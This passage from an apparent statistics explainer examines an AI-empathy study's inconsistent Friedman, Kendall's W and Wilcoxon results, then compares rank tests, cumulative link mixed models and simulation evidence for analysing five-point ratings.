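| Each general-purpose model against each specialised one (four Wilcoxon tests, Bonferroni-corrected) | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B against Phi-3-Mini | p = 0.11 |
| Mean for Qwen2.5-3B | 3.65 (SD 0.40) |
| Mean for Phi-3-Mini | 3.45 (SD 0.45) |
| Mean for MentalHealthBot | 3.15 (SD 0.50) |
| Mean for TherapyBot | 3.10 (SD 0.52) |

W is the Friedman statistic divided by N(k − 1), so the reported χ² gives a different W for each choice of block. The last column below converts W into wins, assuming no ties, two equally good general-purpose models and two equally good specialised ones.

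| Blocks | N | Largest possible χ² | W if χ² = 18.42 | Prompts on which a general-purpose model beats a specialised one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 | 9 | Impossible | – |
| Prompts | 50 | 150 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Rater–prompt pairs | 150 | 450 | 0.04 | 61% |
| Number implied by W = 0.62 | about 10 | 30 | 0.61 | 94% |

The three raters cannot have been the blocks, because χ² would then be at most 9. Using 50 prompts or 150 pairs as blocks could produce the reported χ², but not together with the reported W. The two figures are consistent only with about ten blocks, and the described design has no unit that numbers about ten.

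Ten blocks would contradict the Wilcoxon results. Even if one model scored higher than the other in all ten blocks, the exact p-value would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, and the Bonferroni correction for six pairs would raise it to 0.0117. A corrected p-value below 0.001 needs at least 14 non-zero differences. Therefore, if the Friedman statistic, W and the Wilcoxon results describe the same table, no number of blocks is consistent with all three.

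A difference in the treatment of ties is unlikely to explain the gap. Correcting W but not χ² for ties could produce both figures from 50 blocks only if all four models scored exactly the same on at least two thirds of the prompts.

The standard deviations reported for Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-Mini are too small to come from individual ratings. Whole-number scores with Qwen2.5-3B's mean of 3.65 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.48, which occurs when every score is a 3 or a 4, but the reported figure is 0.40. Phi-3-Mini's mean of 3.45 requires at least 0.50, and the reported figure is 0.45. Medians of three ratings are also whole numbers, so the figures cannot describe those either. They could describe averages over the three raters, which would make prompts the natural blocks, but the Friedman test may have used a different table.

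### If W measures agreement between raters

The most charitable reading is that W comes from another table, with the three raters as rows and the 200 replies as columns, and measures how similarly the students ranked the replies. The reported kappa makes this plausible. If the students mostly used two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, a kappa of 0.78 would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.78 and a tie-corrected W of about 0.85. Some software omits the tie correction by default. Without it, the many ties would reduce W to about 0.64 if the two scores were equally common, or 0.57 if one were twice as common as the other. The reported 0.62 lies between these values. However, the paper describes W as agreement on the ranking of the models "across prompts", which does not match this reading.

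This reading removes the contradiction, because only the combination of W and χ² implied ten blocks. But W then no longer supports the claim that the differences between the models were large. With 50 prompts as blocks, W would be 0.12, which is "small" by the paper's thresholds. With 150 pairs as blocks, it would be 0.04, or "negligible". A general-purpose model that won 70% of the comparisons would still have a lead worth knowing about, so the win rate is more informative here than either label.

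The strength of the Friedman result also depends on the choice of block. With prompts as blocks, χ² = 18.42 gives p = 0.0004, which is strong evidence that these three students rated some models higher than others. With the 150 pairs as blocks, the analyst would have to divide χ² by the design effect to allow for the shared replies. If the students' rankings of the four replies to a prompt had an average correlation of 0.78, the same value as the kappa, the design effect would be 2.56. χ² would then fall to 7.2 and p would rise to 0.07. The result would stay significant at the 0.05 level only if the correlation were below about 0.68.

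The order of the means does not depend on any of this, and it matches the order from the automated judge. The average scores each student gave the four models would help show whether other people would agree with the three students. Three raters who rank the models in the same order are much better evidence of that than one rater with a strong preference and two with none.

A sentence in the paper such as "We averaged the three raters' scores for each reply and ran the Friedman test over 50 prompts" would have prevented most of the difficulty. Omissions like this are common. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which reviewed human evaluations from a leading language-processing conference in 2019, 34% of experiments did not report the number of ratings per item and 28% did not report the number of raters. Al Kafi and colleagues link to a repository with their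 code and state that all the datasets they used are public, but they do not specifically mention the students' 600 ratings, which would show which table produced each statistic.

### Matching the test to the design

The Friedman test is suitable only when a study compares three or more models, every block contains a score for every model, and the blocks are independent.

If different people rate each model, no rater has a row of scores covering all the models. The Kruskal–Wallis test can then compare the groups, as long as each rater contributes only one number. A rater who scores 50 replies from one model should contribute the average or median of those scores, or the analysis has the same problem as the example with the two rats.

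*Cochran's Q* is the usual test for yes/no judgements, such as whether a reply is empathetic at all. It gives the same result as the tie-corrected Friedman test on scores of 0 and 1. In the earlier example, where Z alone got a 5 on eight of 20 prompts, counting a 5 as "yes" and a 4 as "no" gives a Cochran's Q of 16, the same as the Friedman statistic.

Missing ratings are a common problem because the ordinary Friedman test does not allow them, and dropping every incomplete row can discard a lot of data. If the gaps are planned, the *Durbin test* may apply. It requires a *balanced incomplete block design*, in which every rater scores the same number of models and every pair of models is scored by the same number of raters. For example, seven raters can cover seven models by scoring three each, with exactly one rater scoring both models in any pair. The US standards institute NIST notes that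 the Durbin test reduces to the Friedman test when nothing is missing. If the gaps are irregular, the *Skillings–Mack test* can handle almost any pattern of missing scores. Neither test can correct the bias that arises if raters skip the replies they dislike.

None of these rank tests can generalise to new raters and new prompts at the same time, because each treats only one set of blocks as the sample. PsyTeachR's *Linear mixed-effects models with crossed random factors* explains that a claim about both has to allow for the uncertainty from sampling raters and from sampling prompts. Mixed models do this by including raters and prompts as separate sources of variation.

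| Design | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Two models, scored in the same blocks | Sign test, or Wilcoxon signed-rank test if the sizes of the differences are meaningful |
| Three or more models, every model scored in every block | Friedman test, then pairwise tests with Holm's correction |
| Different raters for each model | Kruskal–Wallis test, with one number per rater |
| Yes/no scores in complete blocks | Cochran's Q |
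| Ratings missing according to a balanced plan | Durbin test |
| Ratings missing irregularly | Skillings–Mack test |
| Several raters and several prompts, with conclusions about both | Mixed model, ordinal for a single five-point item |

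## Cumulative link mixed models: the main alternative

A *cumulative link mixed model* (CLMM) is a regression for ordered categories that allows for differences between raters and between prompts. It treats the raters and prompts as samples, so its conclusions can extend to new raters and new prompts at the same time.

### From an impression to a score

The regression assumes that a rater's impression of a reply's empathy can fall anywhere on a continuous scale. The rating form has only five answers, so four *cutpoints*, τ₁ to τ₄, divide the scale into five bands. An impression below τ₁ becomes a 1, one between τ₁ and τ₂ becomes a 2, and so on, up to a 5 for anything above τ₄. Statisticians call the impression a *latent variable* because nobody observes it.

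The bands can have different widths, so the step from 3 to 4 does not have to equal the step from 4 to 5. For one set of five-point ratings in the tutorial *Cumulative Logit Link Mixed-effects Models*, the estimated band for a 2 was 1.95 units wide and the band for a 3 was 1.06 units wide.

Each impression is the sum of a model effect, a rater effect, a prompt effect and a random remainder, ε. The score is j or lower when this sum is no higher than τ_j, so

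P(Y ≤ j) = F(τ_j − model effect − rater effect − prompt effect)

where F(x) is the probability that ε is x or lower. In the *logit* version F(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and in the *probit* version it comes from the normal distribution. The two usually fit about equally well, according to Syiem and Velloso. The impression has no natural zero or unit, so the software sets one model's effect to zero and fixes the spread of ε.

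Suppose the cutpoints are −4, −2.5, −1 and 1 in the logit version, an older model has an effect of 0 and a newer one has an effect of 1. For an average rater and prompt, the other two effects are 0. The older model then gets a 4 or lower with probability F(1) = 0.73 and a 3 or lower with probability F(−1) = 0.27, so the probability of exactly 4 is 0.46. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

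| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 6% | 19% | 46% | 27% |
| Newer model | 1% | 2% | 9% | 38% | 50% |

The odds of a 5 (its probability divided by the probability of any other score) rise from 0.37 to 1, and the odds of a 4 or 5 rise from 2.72 to 7.39. The shift of 1 multiplies the odds at every cutpoint by e (about 2.72), which is why statisticians call the logit version the *proportional odds model*.

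The analyst knows the scores and has to estimate the cutpoints and effects from them. Syiem and Velloso illustrate this with the probit version. If 10% of the scores in the reference condition are 1s, τ₁ is about −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. If another 15% are 2s, 25% of the scores are 2 or lower, so τ₂ is about −0.67. The software estimates all the cutpoints and effects together by searching for the values that make the observed scores most probable.

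### Rater and prompt effects

A strict rater has a negative effect and a generous one a positive effect. In the example, with rater effects of −1.5, 0 and 2, the results would be:

| Rater | Chance of a 5, older model | Chance of a 5, newer model | Mean score, older model | Mean score, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8% | 18% | 3.11 | 3.66 |
| Average | 27% | 50% | 3.91 | 4.34 |
| Generous | 73% | 88% | 4.67 | 4.86 |

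The same improvement adds 0.55 points to the strict rater's score but only 0.19 to that of the generous rater, whose scores are already near the top of the scale.

The model effects are *fixed effects*, because the researcher wants to compare those particular models. The rater and prompt effects are *random effects*, meaning the regression treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of 0 and estimates how widely they vary. A "mixed" regression has both kinds. Raters and prompts are *crossed* because each rater scores replies to many prompts and several raters score the replies to each prompt.

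In R, the function clmm in the package ordinal fits the regression. The data need one row per rating, with columns for the score (stored as an ordered category), the model, the rater and the prompt:

```
clmm(score ~ model + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt), data = ratings)
```

The terms in brackets are *random intercepts*, which allow for harsher raters and for prompts that tend to get lower ratings, but assume these effects are the same for every model. They do not account for raters' preferences for particular models, so this regression has the same pseudoreplication problem as a Friedman test with rater–prompt pairs as blocks.

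*Random slopes* solve this by letting the differences between models vary from rater to rater and from prompt to prompt. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, give the fullest version, which for these data would contain the terms (model | rater) and (model | prompt). With four models, each of these terms has ten variances and correlations to estimate, far too many for three raters. A simpler version uses one variance for each kind of variation:

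```
clmm(score ~ model + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt) +
     (1 | rater:model) + (1 | prompt:model), data = ratings)
```

The term rater:model represents how much each rater likes each model. The term prompt:model represents how good each model's reply to each prompt was.

### What it adds to the rank tests

A CLMM uses all 600 individual ratings from three raters, four models and 50 prompts. It cannot use averages, because a value such as 4.33 is not one of the rating categories. To test whether any models differ, as the Friedman test does, the analyst fits the regression with and without the model term and compares the two fits. For pairwise comparisons, Syiem and Velloso suggest the R package emmeans, and the analyst can then apply Holm's procedure to the results.

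The regression also estimates the size of each difference, with an interval. In one of Syiem and Velloso's examples, 30 people rated from 0 to 10 how physically demanding it was to exercise along with a video, using displays with three kinds of height adjustment. In the probit version, manual adjustment raised the impression of effort by 0.76 standard deviations of ε compared with automatic adjustment (95% interval 0.20 to 1.31, p = 0.008). The same person would therefore find manual adjustment more demanding about 70% of the time (95% interval 56% to 82%). People varied more than the conditions did, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

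Missing ratings are less of a problem than in a Friedman test, because a rater who skips one reply still contributes their other ratings. Different raters can score different replies, as long as their assignments overlap enough to show whether high scores come from generous raters or good models. As with the Durbin and Skillings–Mack tests, the results are biased if raters skip the replies they dislike.

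Analysts can also add *covariates*, which are other variables that may affect the scores. An interaction between the rater's profession and the language model would test whether psychiatrists and volunteers prefer different models. Adding reply length is less straightforward, because the model comparison then assumes replies of equal length. A model may seem more empathetic because it writes more.

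### How it relates to the Wilcoxon rank-sum test

One test based on the proportional odds model uses the same statistic as the Wilcoxon *rank-sum* test when two separate groups of people each rate one of two language models and no random effects are needed. The rank-sum test ranks all the scores together and adds up the ranks for one language model. Unlike the signed-rank test, it is for independent groups and subtracts no scores.

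The proportional odds model can test for a difference by measuring how quickly the fit improves as the shift moves away from zero. A score of j then contributes

F_j + F_{j−1} − 1

where F_j is the proportion of all the scores that are j or lower. For the scores 3, 4, 4 and 5, the contributions are −0.75, 0, 0 and 0.75. The ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4, which have the same relative spacing. In general the contribution is (2R − n − 1)/n, where R is the score's rank and n is the number of scores. Adding up one model's contributions therefore gives its rank sum on a different scale.

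After rescaling, the rank-sum statistic estimates the probability that one model's reply scores higher than the other's, counting ties as half. In the earlier example, if an average rater scored one reply from each model, the newer model would score higher 48% of the time and lower 20% of the time, which gives a probability of 64%. *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (Harrell, 2022) uses simulations to show that this probability and the odds ratio (2.72 in the example) correspond almost perfectly.

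The Friedman test fits the same pattern. If each block has its own four cutpoints, the contributions become ranks within blocks, and their totals are proportional to the differences between the Friedman rank sums and their average. A CLMM instead has one set of four cutpoints, which shift up or down together for each rater and prompt, so it can use comparisons between blocks that the Friedman test discards.

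### What the regression assumes

Sharing the cutpoints also restricts the model. One rater may use the whole scale while another gives only 3s and 4s. The Friedman test can handle this difference, but shifting all the cutpoints by the same amount cannot account for it.

The model also assumes that raters have a continuous impression, which no rating can confirm directly. This assumption is plausible for perceived empathy, since people can usually tell that one reply is slightly warmer than another even if both deserve a 4. It would be less plausible if raters worked through a checklist and gave a point for each item.

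A standard CLMM also assumes that impressions vary equally for every language model. Suppose another language model has the same average impression as the older model above, but twice the spread. Then 38% of its replies get a 5 and 12% get a 1, compared with 27% and 2% for the older model. A *location-scale* model allows for this by estimating each language model's spread as well as its average.

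The erratic model also violates the proportional odds assumption. Its odds of scoring a 5 are 1.65 times the older model's, but its odds of scoring above 1 are 0.14 times the older model's. A single odds ratio would average these and hide the extra 1s. A *partial proportional odds* model lets some effects differ between cutpoints, and the Brant test checks whether this is necessary.

Some statisticians think that critics make too much of the proportional odds assumption. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, points out that the rank-sum test has the best possible power only if the odds are proportional, yet reviewers seldom criticise it for this. Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, also quotes Stephen Senn's argument that if two statisticians split a three-point scale in different places, anyone who would accept either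 split should accept the compromise that the proportional odds model produces. This argument works when both splits show an effect in the same direction, but for the erratic model the effects are in opposite directions, so researchers should report the proportions of 1s and 5s alongside any single odds ratio.

Software limits how far an analyst can relax these assumptions. In the January 2026 version of the ordinal package, clmm does not yet allow unequal spreads or effects that differ between cutpoints (Christensen, 2026, *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*). The older function clmm2 allows both but accepts only one random term, so it cannot include random effects for both raters and prompts. The package must average over every value the random effects could take. With more than one random term, it can do this only with the Laplace approximation, which is less accurate than other methods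 available for a single term.

The high scores of current chatbots can cause another problem. If every reply from one chatbot gets a 5, any larger effect would fit the data at least as well, so the estimate grows without limit and its standard error becomes meaningless.

### With only three raters

Data from three raters give very little information about how much raters in general vary. Even if a study measured each rater's preference for one model over another exactly, the standard deviation among all raters could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. The usual p-values don't account for this uncertainty. They also rely on a variance estimate that, with three raters, is too low by a third on average.

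The consequences can be serious. Suppose two models are equally popular among people in general, but individual raters have clear preferences. With so many prompts that taste is the only remaining source of uncertainty, the calculation gives:

| Raters | 95% interval for the standard deviation, relative to the estimate | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 10% |
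| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 6% |

Random slopes still help, because without them the false-positive rate would approach 100% as the number of prompts grew. But even with a CLMM, three raters are too few to support a claim about people in general. If the claim is only about those three, the analyst can treat their effects and tastes as fixed, so there is no rater variation to estimate.

*Bayesian* fitting offers a partial solution. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution of the values considered plausible before the analyst sees the ratings, and updates it with the data. The resulting intervals reflect every plausible amount of rater variation instead of relying on one estimate, so they are wider when there are few raters. A prior also keeps the estimated effect finite when a model gets only 5s. The R package brms fits these regressions, with formulas much like those of the ordinal package. Syiem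 and Velloso describe a default prior for the cutpoints that makes all scores equally likely at the start.

Priors can draw on earlier studies. Festor and colleagues found that raters accounted for about 30% of the variation and texts for about 20%. As a rough guide, this implies that the standard deviation of rater effects is about three quarters that of ε. That figure describes harshness, but taste matters more when every rater scores every model. Estimating taste requires studies in which many people score several models. With three raters, the prior strongly affects the result, so an analyst should try several priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

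### A reanalysis that disagreed with ANOVA

Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study in which 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. Some did the task themselves, and the others watched one of three kinds of avatar do it. Everyone then answered nine questions about workload. The original analysis of variance found no significant differences on any question. Syiem and Velloso used ordinal regression, without random effects because each person learned in only one way, and found two significant differences. People who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand than those who did the task (a shift of −0.675, standard error 0.288, p = 0.019) and more stress (+0.598, standard error 0.286, p = 0.037). For physical demand, the logit version of the model gave an odds ratio of 0.30.

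Syiem and Velloso explain that most people in the self-avatar group rated physical demand from 0 to 3, but a cluster of 13s raised the mean. The analysis of variance compared means, so it could have missed a real difference in the rest of the scores.

This is possible, but the disagreement does not show which analysis was right, because the two methods tested different hypotheses. The analysis of variance tested all four groups at once, while each regression p-value compared one group with the group that did the task. Three such comparisons for each of nine questions make 27 tests, and one or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Correcting for only the three comparisons within a question raises the p-values to 0.058 and 0.11.

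Syiem and Velloso also report in a footnote that a Kruskal–Wallis test of the same two groups found no significant difference in physical demand. That test uses only the order of the scores, so its result cannot be due to an assumption of equal steps. With two groups, it is equivalent to the rank-sum test, which usually agrees closely with the proportional odds model. The evidence for a difference was therefore borderline. In real data, nobody knows whether the groups differ, so comparing the error rates of the two methods requires simulated ratings.

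### Linear mixed models and the aligned rank transform

A *linear mixed model* can include the same random effects as a CLMM, but it assumes that the steps between scores are equal. It also assumes that an improvement adds the same number of points for every rater. In the earlier example, the newer model gained 0.44 points with the average rater. Adding this to the generous rater's mean of 4.67 for the older model would give 5.11, above the top of the scale.

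The main advantages of a linear mixed model are that its results are in rating-scale points, which readers understand, and that software can adjust the p-values for a small number of raters. Howcroft and Rieser used such an adjustment, although their simulations favoured ordinal regression overall. With three raters, a linear mixed model with adjusted p-values and random slopes may be a safer test than an ordinary CLMM, even though its assumptions about the scale are less realistic.

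The *aligned rank transform* (ART) is a rank method for studies with two or more factors, such as four models and two kinds of prompt. To test one factor, it subtracts all other estimated effects from the scores, ranks the results and runs an analysis of variance on the ranks. Its developers say on the University of Washington's *ARTool* page that it has appropriate false-positive rates and suitable power. Researchers still use it in work on empathy. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven-point ratings of how close people felt to a chatbot, because the ratings were not normally distributed.

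Syiem and Velloso object that ART calculates averages and differences from the raw scores before ranking them, so it still assumes equal steps between scores. The subtraction also breaks ties. If the method subtracts 4.6 from the scores in one group and 4.5 from those in another, every 5 in the second group ranks above every 5 in the first. A small chance difference between averages can then look like a consistent preference.

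In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez simulated 12 people rating three interface techniques at four levels of difficulty. The ratings used a five-point scale, with most scores near the top and no real differences. ART falsely detected effects of technique (p = 0.00016) and difficulty (p = 0.0011), while Friedman tests gave p = 0.24 and 0.83. Their wider simulations found the same problem with scales of 5, 7 and 11 points, and they recommend abandoning ART. A CLMM can include several factors and their interactions without doing arithmetic on the scores.

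## Simulation studies: how often the tests miss or invent differences

In a *power simulation*, a researcher decides what the truth is, generates ratings from it and counts how often a test detects it:

1. Choose the true difference between the models, the amount by which raters and prompts vary, and the number of each.
2. Generate a set of random ratings from those values.
3. Run the test and record whether the result is significant.
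4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

The proportion of significant results estimates the test's power, or its false-positive rate if the true difference is zero. Power means little without the false-positive rate, because a test that always gave a significant result would have perfect power. Both estimates become more precise with more repeats. If a test has 80% power, an estimate from 100 repeats can easily be wrong by 8 percentage points, and one from 10,000 by 0.8.

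Simple cases need only a calculation. For an average rater and prompt, the newer model in the ordinal regression example scores higher than the older one 48% of the time and lower 20% of the time. With two models the Friedman test is the sign test, and a normal approximation gives its power:

| Prompts | One comparison (limit 0.05) | One of six comparisons, Bonferroni-corrected (limit 0.0083) |
|---|---|---|
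| 30 | 46% | 21% |
| 50 | 69% | 41% |
| 100 | 94% | 80% |

This is quite a large difference, since the newer model gets almost twice as many 5s. Even so, a study of four models with 50 prompts would probably miss it after correction.

### What the Friedman test loses by ranking

The usual benchmark for the Friedman test is its *efficiency* relative to repeated-measures ANOVA, the version of ANOVA for scores from the same blocks. An efficiency of 0.76 means that ANOVA with 76 blocks has about the same power as the Friedman test with 100. For normally distributed data and large samples, the efficiency is

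0.955k / (k + 1)

where k is the number of models. Baguley, in *Beware the Friedman test!*, uses this formula to argue that psychologists should stop treating the test as a rank version of ANOVA.

The formula assumes continuous data, so it doesn't describe ratings from 1 to 5. For comparison, the last column below applies the same large-sample reasoning to the older model's scores (2% ones, 6% twos, 19% threes, 46% fours and 27% fives). This calculation assumes normally distributed impressions and equally difficult prompts.

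| Models | Efficiency, continuous normal data | Extra blocks needed | Efficiency, five-point example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 57% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 40% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 31% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 26% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 18% | 0.96 |

The loss of power is much smaller with five-point ratings. The Friedman test ignores the sizes of the differences, but when nearly all the scores are 3s, 4s and 5s, most differences are 0 or 1 anyway. With four models, the test would need about 8% more prompts than ANOVA, rather than the textbook 31%. The 8% is only a rough guide because real prompts vary in difficulty, but the textbook figure probably overstates how many extra prompts the test needs for empathy ratings.

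The efficiency also depends on the shape of the distribution. With the Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than the normal, the factor of 0.955 becomes 1.5. With four models, the Friedman test then has an efficiency of 1.2, so it needs fewer blocks than ANOVA for the same power.

Zimmerman and Zumbo (1993), in *Relative power of the Wilcoxon test*, checked the theory by simulating related samples from six continuous distributions (normal, uniform, mixed-normal, exponential, Laplace and Cauchy) and comparing two, three or four conditions. The Friedman test performed like the sign test for every distribution. An alternative, which ranks all the scores together and runs a repeated-measures ANOVA on the ranks, performed like the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

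Baguley recommends this alternative because it keeps information about the size of differences. The advice is sound for continuous measurements such as pulse rates, but on a five-point item, ranking all the scores together only replaces the five possible scores with five other numbers. The worked example has three 2s, twelve 3s, twelve 4s and five 5s, so the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 would become 2, 9.5, 21.5 and 30. The ANOVA would then treat the step from 3 to 4 as 1.6 times the step from 2 to 3, only because the rater gave so many 3s and 4s. Kornbrot's rank difference test has the same weakness.

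### False positives in the Friedman test and Kendall's W

Legendre tested how often the chi-squared and permutation versions of the Kendall's W test find agreement when there is none. In the simulations, 2 to 30 judges ranked 5 to 100 objects at random, with 10,000 repeats for each combination and 999 shuffles for each permutation test. In an empathy study, the judges would be the blocks. The chi-squared test gave too few false positives with fewer than 20 judges, and the permutation test gave the right number.

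To measure power, Legendre simulated 5 or 10 judges ranking 20 objects. Some judges shared an opinion, with varying amounts of noise, and the rest ranked at random. The permutation test detected the agreement more often, but its advantage shrank as the number of judges grew.

He also simulated divided panels, in which ten judges ranked 50 objects. Eight of the judges belonged to three small groups whose members had similar opinions. The test detected agreement in 97% of runs when the groups' opinions were unrelated, but detected none when they were opposed, with correlations of −0.3 between groups. A non-significant W therefore does not rule out strong agreement among some of the raters.

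*Testing for concordance between several criteria* (Marozzi, 2014) extended this work by adding the F version of the test and several kinds of dependence between judges. The chi-squared test was again too conservative. The F and permutation tests both had correct false-positive rates and similar power, so Marozzi preferred the F test, which is easier to compute.

Marozzi's result seems to contradict the simulations by Jan and Shieh, in which the F test gave too many false positives with few blocks. The results differ because they come from two F tests that share the same statistic but use different degrees of freedom. Jan and Shieh's finding concerns Iman and Davenport's test. Marozzi used the version that Kendall and Babington Smith published in 1939, which subtracts 2/N from the numerator degrees of freedom, k − 1, and multiplies the result by N − 1 to get the denominator degrees of freedom.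 In the potash experiment with three blocks, using this version instead of Iman and Davenport's raises the p-value from 0.020 to 0.030.

The differences are largest with very few raters. If three raters rank four models at random without ties, their rankings can combine in 576 equally likely ways relative to the first rater's order. Counting them gives the exact false-positive rates:

| Method | Smallest significant Q | False positives at the 5% level |
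|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 8.2 | 1.7% |
| Exact or permutation test | 7.4 | 3.3% |
| Kendall and Babington Smith's F | 7.0 | 5.4% |
| Jan and Shieh's F | 7.0 | 5.4% |
| Iman and Davenport's F | 6.6 | 7.5% |

Even the exact test rejects a true null hypothesis less than 5% of the time, because Q can take only a few values and lowering the critical value to the next one would push the rate above 5%. The permutation test is the best choice for empathy ratings because it allows for ties. The simulations by Legendre and by Jan and Shieh used continuous data without ties, so they don't show how well the approximations work with five-point scores. In R, the kendall.global function in the vegan package runs both the F test and the permutation test, according to its documentation by Blanchet and Legendre.

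### The Wilcoxon test when differences are lopsided

The sharpest recent criticism of the signed-rank test comes from research on search engines. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that researchers adopt the test to avoid assuming normality and overlook its own assumption that differences are symmetric. He drew 100,000 samples for each setting from distributions with a true mean difference of zero. Three of the results were:

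| Pairs | t-test, asymmetric differences | Wilcoxon, asymmetric differences | Wilcoxon, discrete symmetric differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% | 5.1% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 5.0% |

The first row contains zeros because the Wilcoxon test's smallest possible p-value with five pairs is above 0.05. When the distribution of differences was asymmetric, the Wilcoxon test performed worse as the sample grew. The t-test improved with more data because it needs only the average difference to be roughly normal, and averages become more normal in larger samples.

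Urbano measured the asymmetry in 53,703 comparisons between real search systems to check whether such levels are realistic, then ran further simulations at matching levels. With 50 pairs, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% only when the asymmetry was low. The t-test's rate was close to 5% in most cases but reached about 10% under the most extreme asymmetry.

The last column of the table suggests that ties are not a serious problem. Urbano's further simulations included a measure with only 11 possible differences (the share of a search engine's top five results that are relevant), and both tests remained accurate with 50 or more pairs. Two five-point ratings have nine possible differences, so this is fairly close to an empathy study, although the simulated differences were symmetric and those between real ratings may not be.

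Whether the asymmetric results count as false positives depends on the research question. Suppose one model scores 4 on all of 40 prompts, while another scores 5 on 30 prompts and 1 on the other ten. Both have a mean of 4, so a t-test shows no difference. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.43 with 40 prompts, but would give p = 0.02 with 400 prompts in the same proportions. The sign test gives p = 0.002 with 40 prompts, because the second model wins three times as often as it loses.

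All three rank methods can therefore wrongly reject the null hypothesis that the means are equal, although they would be right to reject the null hypothesis that the models are interchangeable. The Friedman test wrongly rejects equal means sooner than the Wilcoxon test because it ignores the size of the losses. Urbano's objection is strong for search engines, where the mean is the quantity of interest, but weaker for a single empathy item, because numbering the categories differently would make these two means unequal. It still shows that a significant Wilcoxon result does not justify a claim about average scores.

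### When comparing means gives the wrong answer

Mean scores can also mislead. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed three leading psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the scores as equally spaced, which they showed produces errors. The top category cuts off high impressions, so a mean score depends on the spread of people's impressions as well as their average.

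The ordinal regression example can reproduce all three of the errors they describe. The older model has an average impression of 0 and a mean score of 3.91. The erratic model has twice the spread, and the table shows what happens as its average impression rises:

| Erratic model's average impression | Its mean score | Comparison of means with the older model | Its wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
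| 0 (equal) | 3.66 | False alarm: seems worse | −4 points |
| 0.3 (better) | 3.77 | Inversion: seems worse | +2 points |
| 0.7 (better) | 3.91 | Miss: seems equal | +9 points |

The sign test and the two-model Friedman test detect the quantity in the last column, which is in percentage points. It has the right direction in the second and third rows. It is slightly off in the first row, but a study would need thousands of prompts to detect a gap that small. Rank tests do better here because, when two symmetric distributions of impressions have the same average, a draw from one is higher than a draw from the other half the time, whatever their spread. Only the ties created by the five categories change this even split.

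Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit regression, though a comparison like this one needs the location-scale version. They add that if the analyst treats the scores as equally spaced, no check on those scores can reliably reveal these errors.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, reply that the choice between means and ranks matters less than whether any single summary is suitable. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad:

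| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

Tests of means and ranks both suggest that students are sad more often, but a larger share of Marines are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues would first check for *stochastic dominance*, which means that, at every point on the scale, one group is at least as likely as the other to score above that point. Here 95% of students and 60% of Marines score above "never", but 20% of students and 30% of Marines score above "often", so neither group dominates.

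The same check is easy to make for empathy scores. If one model has more 5s and also more 1s than another, no single test can determine which is more empathetic, and the answer depends on how harmful a cold reply is. When one distribution dominates, rank tests perform well. Schnuerch and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison by Nanna and Sawilowsky on Likert data, in which the rank-sum test controlled false positives better and had more power than the t-test. That comparison used independent groups, so it does not directly support the signed-rank test.

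### Ordinal and linear mixed models

Howcroft and Rieser ran the most relevant simulation for human ratings of generated text. They fitted ordinal regressions to six datasets of ratings for qualities such as fluency, naturalness and informativeness. They used these regressions to get realistic values for the cutpoints and for the variation between participants and between items.

Howcroft and Rieser then simulated comparisons of two systems with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 items per system. The true difference was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between neighbouring cutpoints. Each participant rated 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems. For every combination, they generated 100 experiments and analysed each with both an ordinal and a linear mixed model.

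The ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every setting, especially when variation was high and the difference was small. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. In the real datasets, nine of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than 0.75 of the distance between cutpoints. Researchers would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power from 100 items and three ratings per text, unless variation was low.

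Howcroft and Rieser simulated only differences above zero, so their paper reports no false-positive rates. They adjusted the linear model's p-values for the limited number of participants, but not the ordinal model's. Some of the ordinal model's apparent power may therefore come from p-values that are too small.

The size of the advantage also suggests this. For the older model's scores, with no rater or prompt effects, comparing means wastes only about 2% of the data relative to an ordinal probit model, according to large-sample theory. Large differences between raters would increase the waste, because generous raters' scores would cluster at the top of the scale, but the scale alone seems unlikely to double the number of items required. Running the same simulation with a true difference of zero would settle the question.

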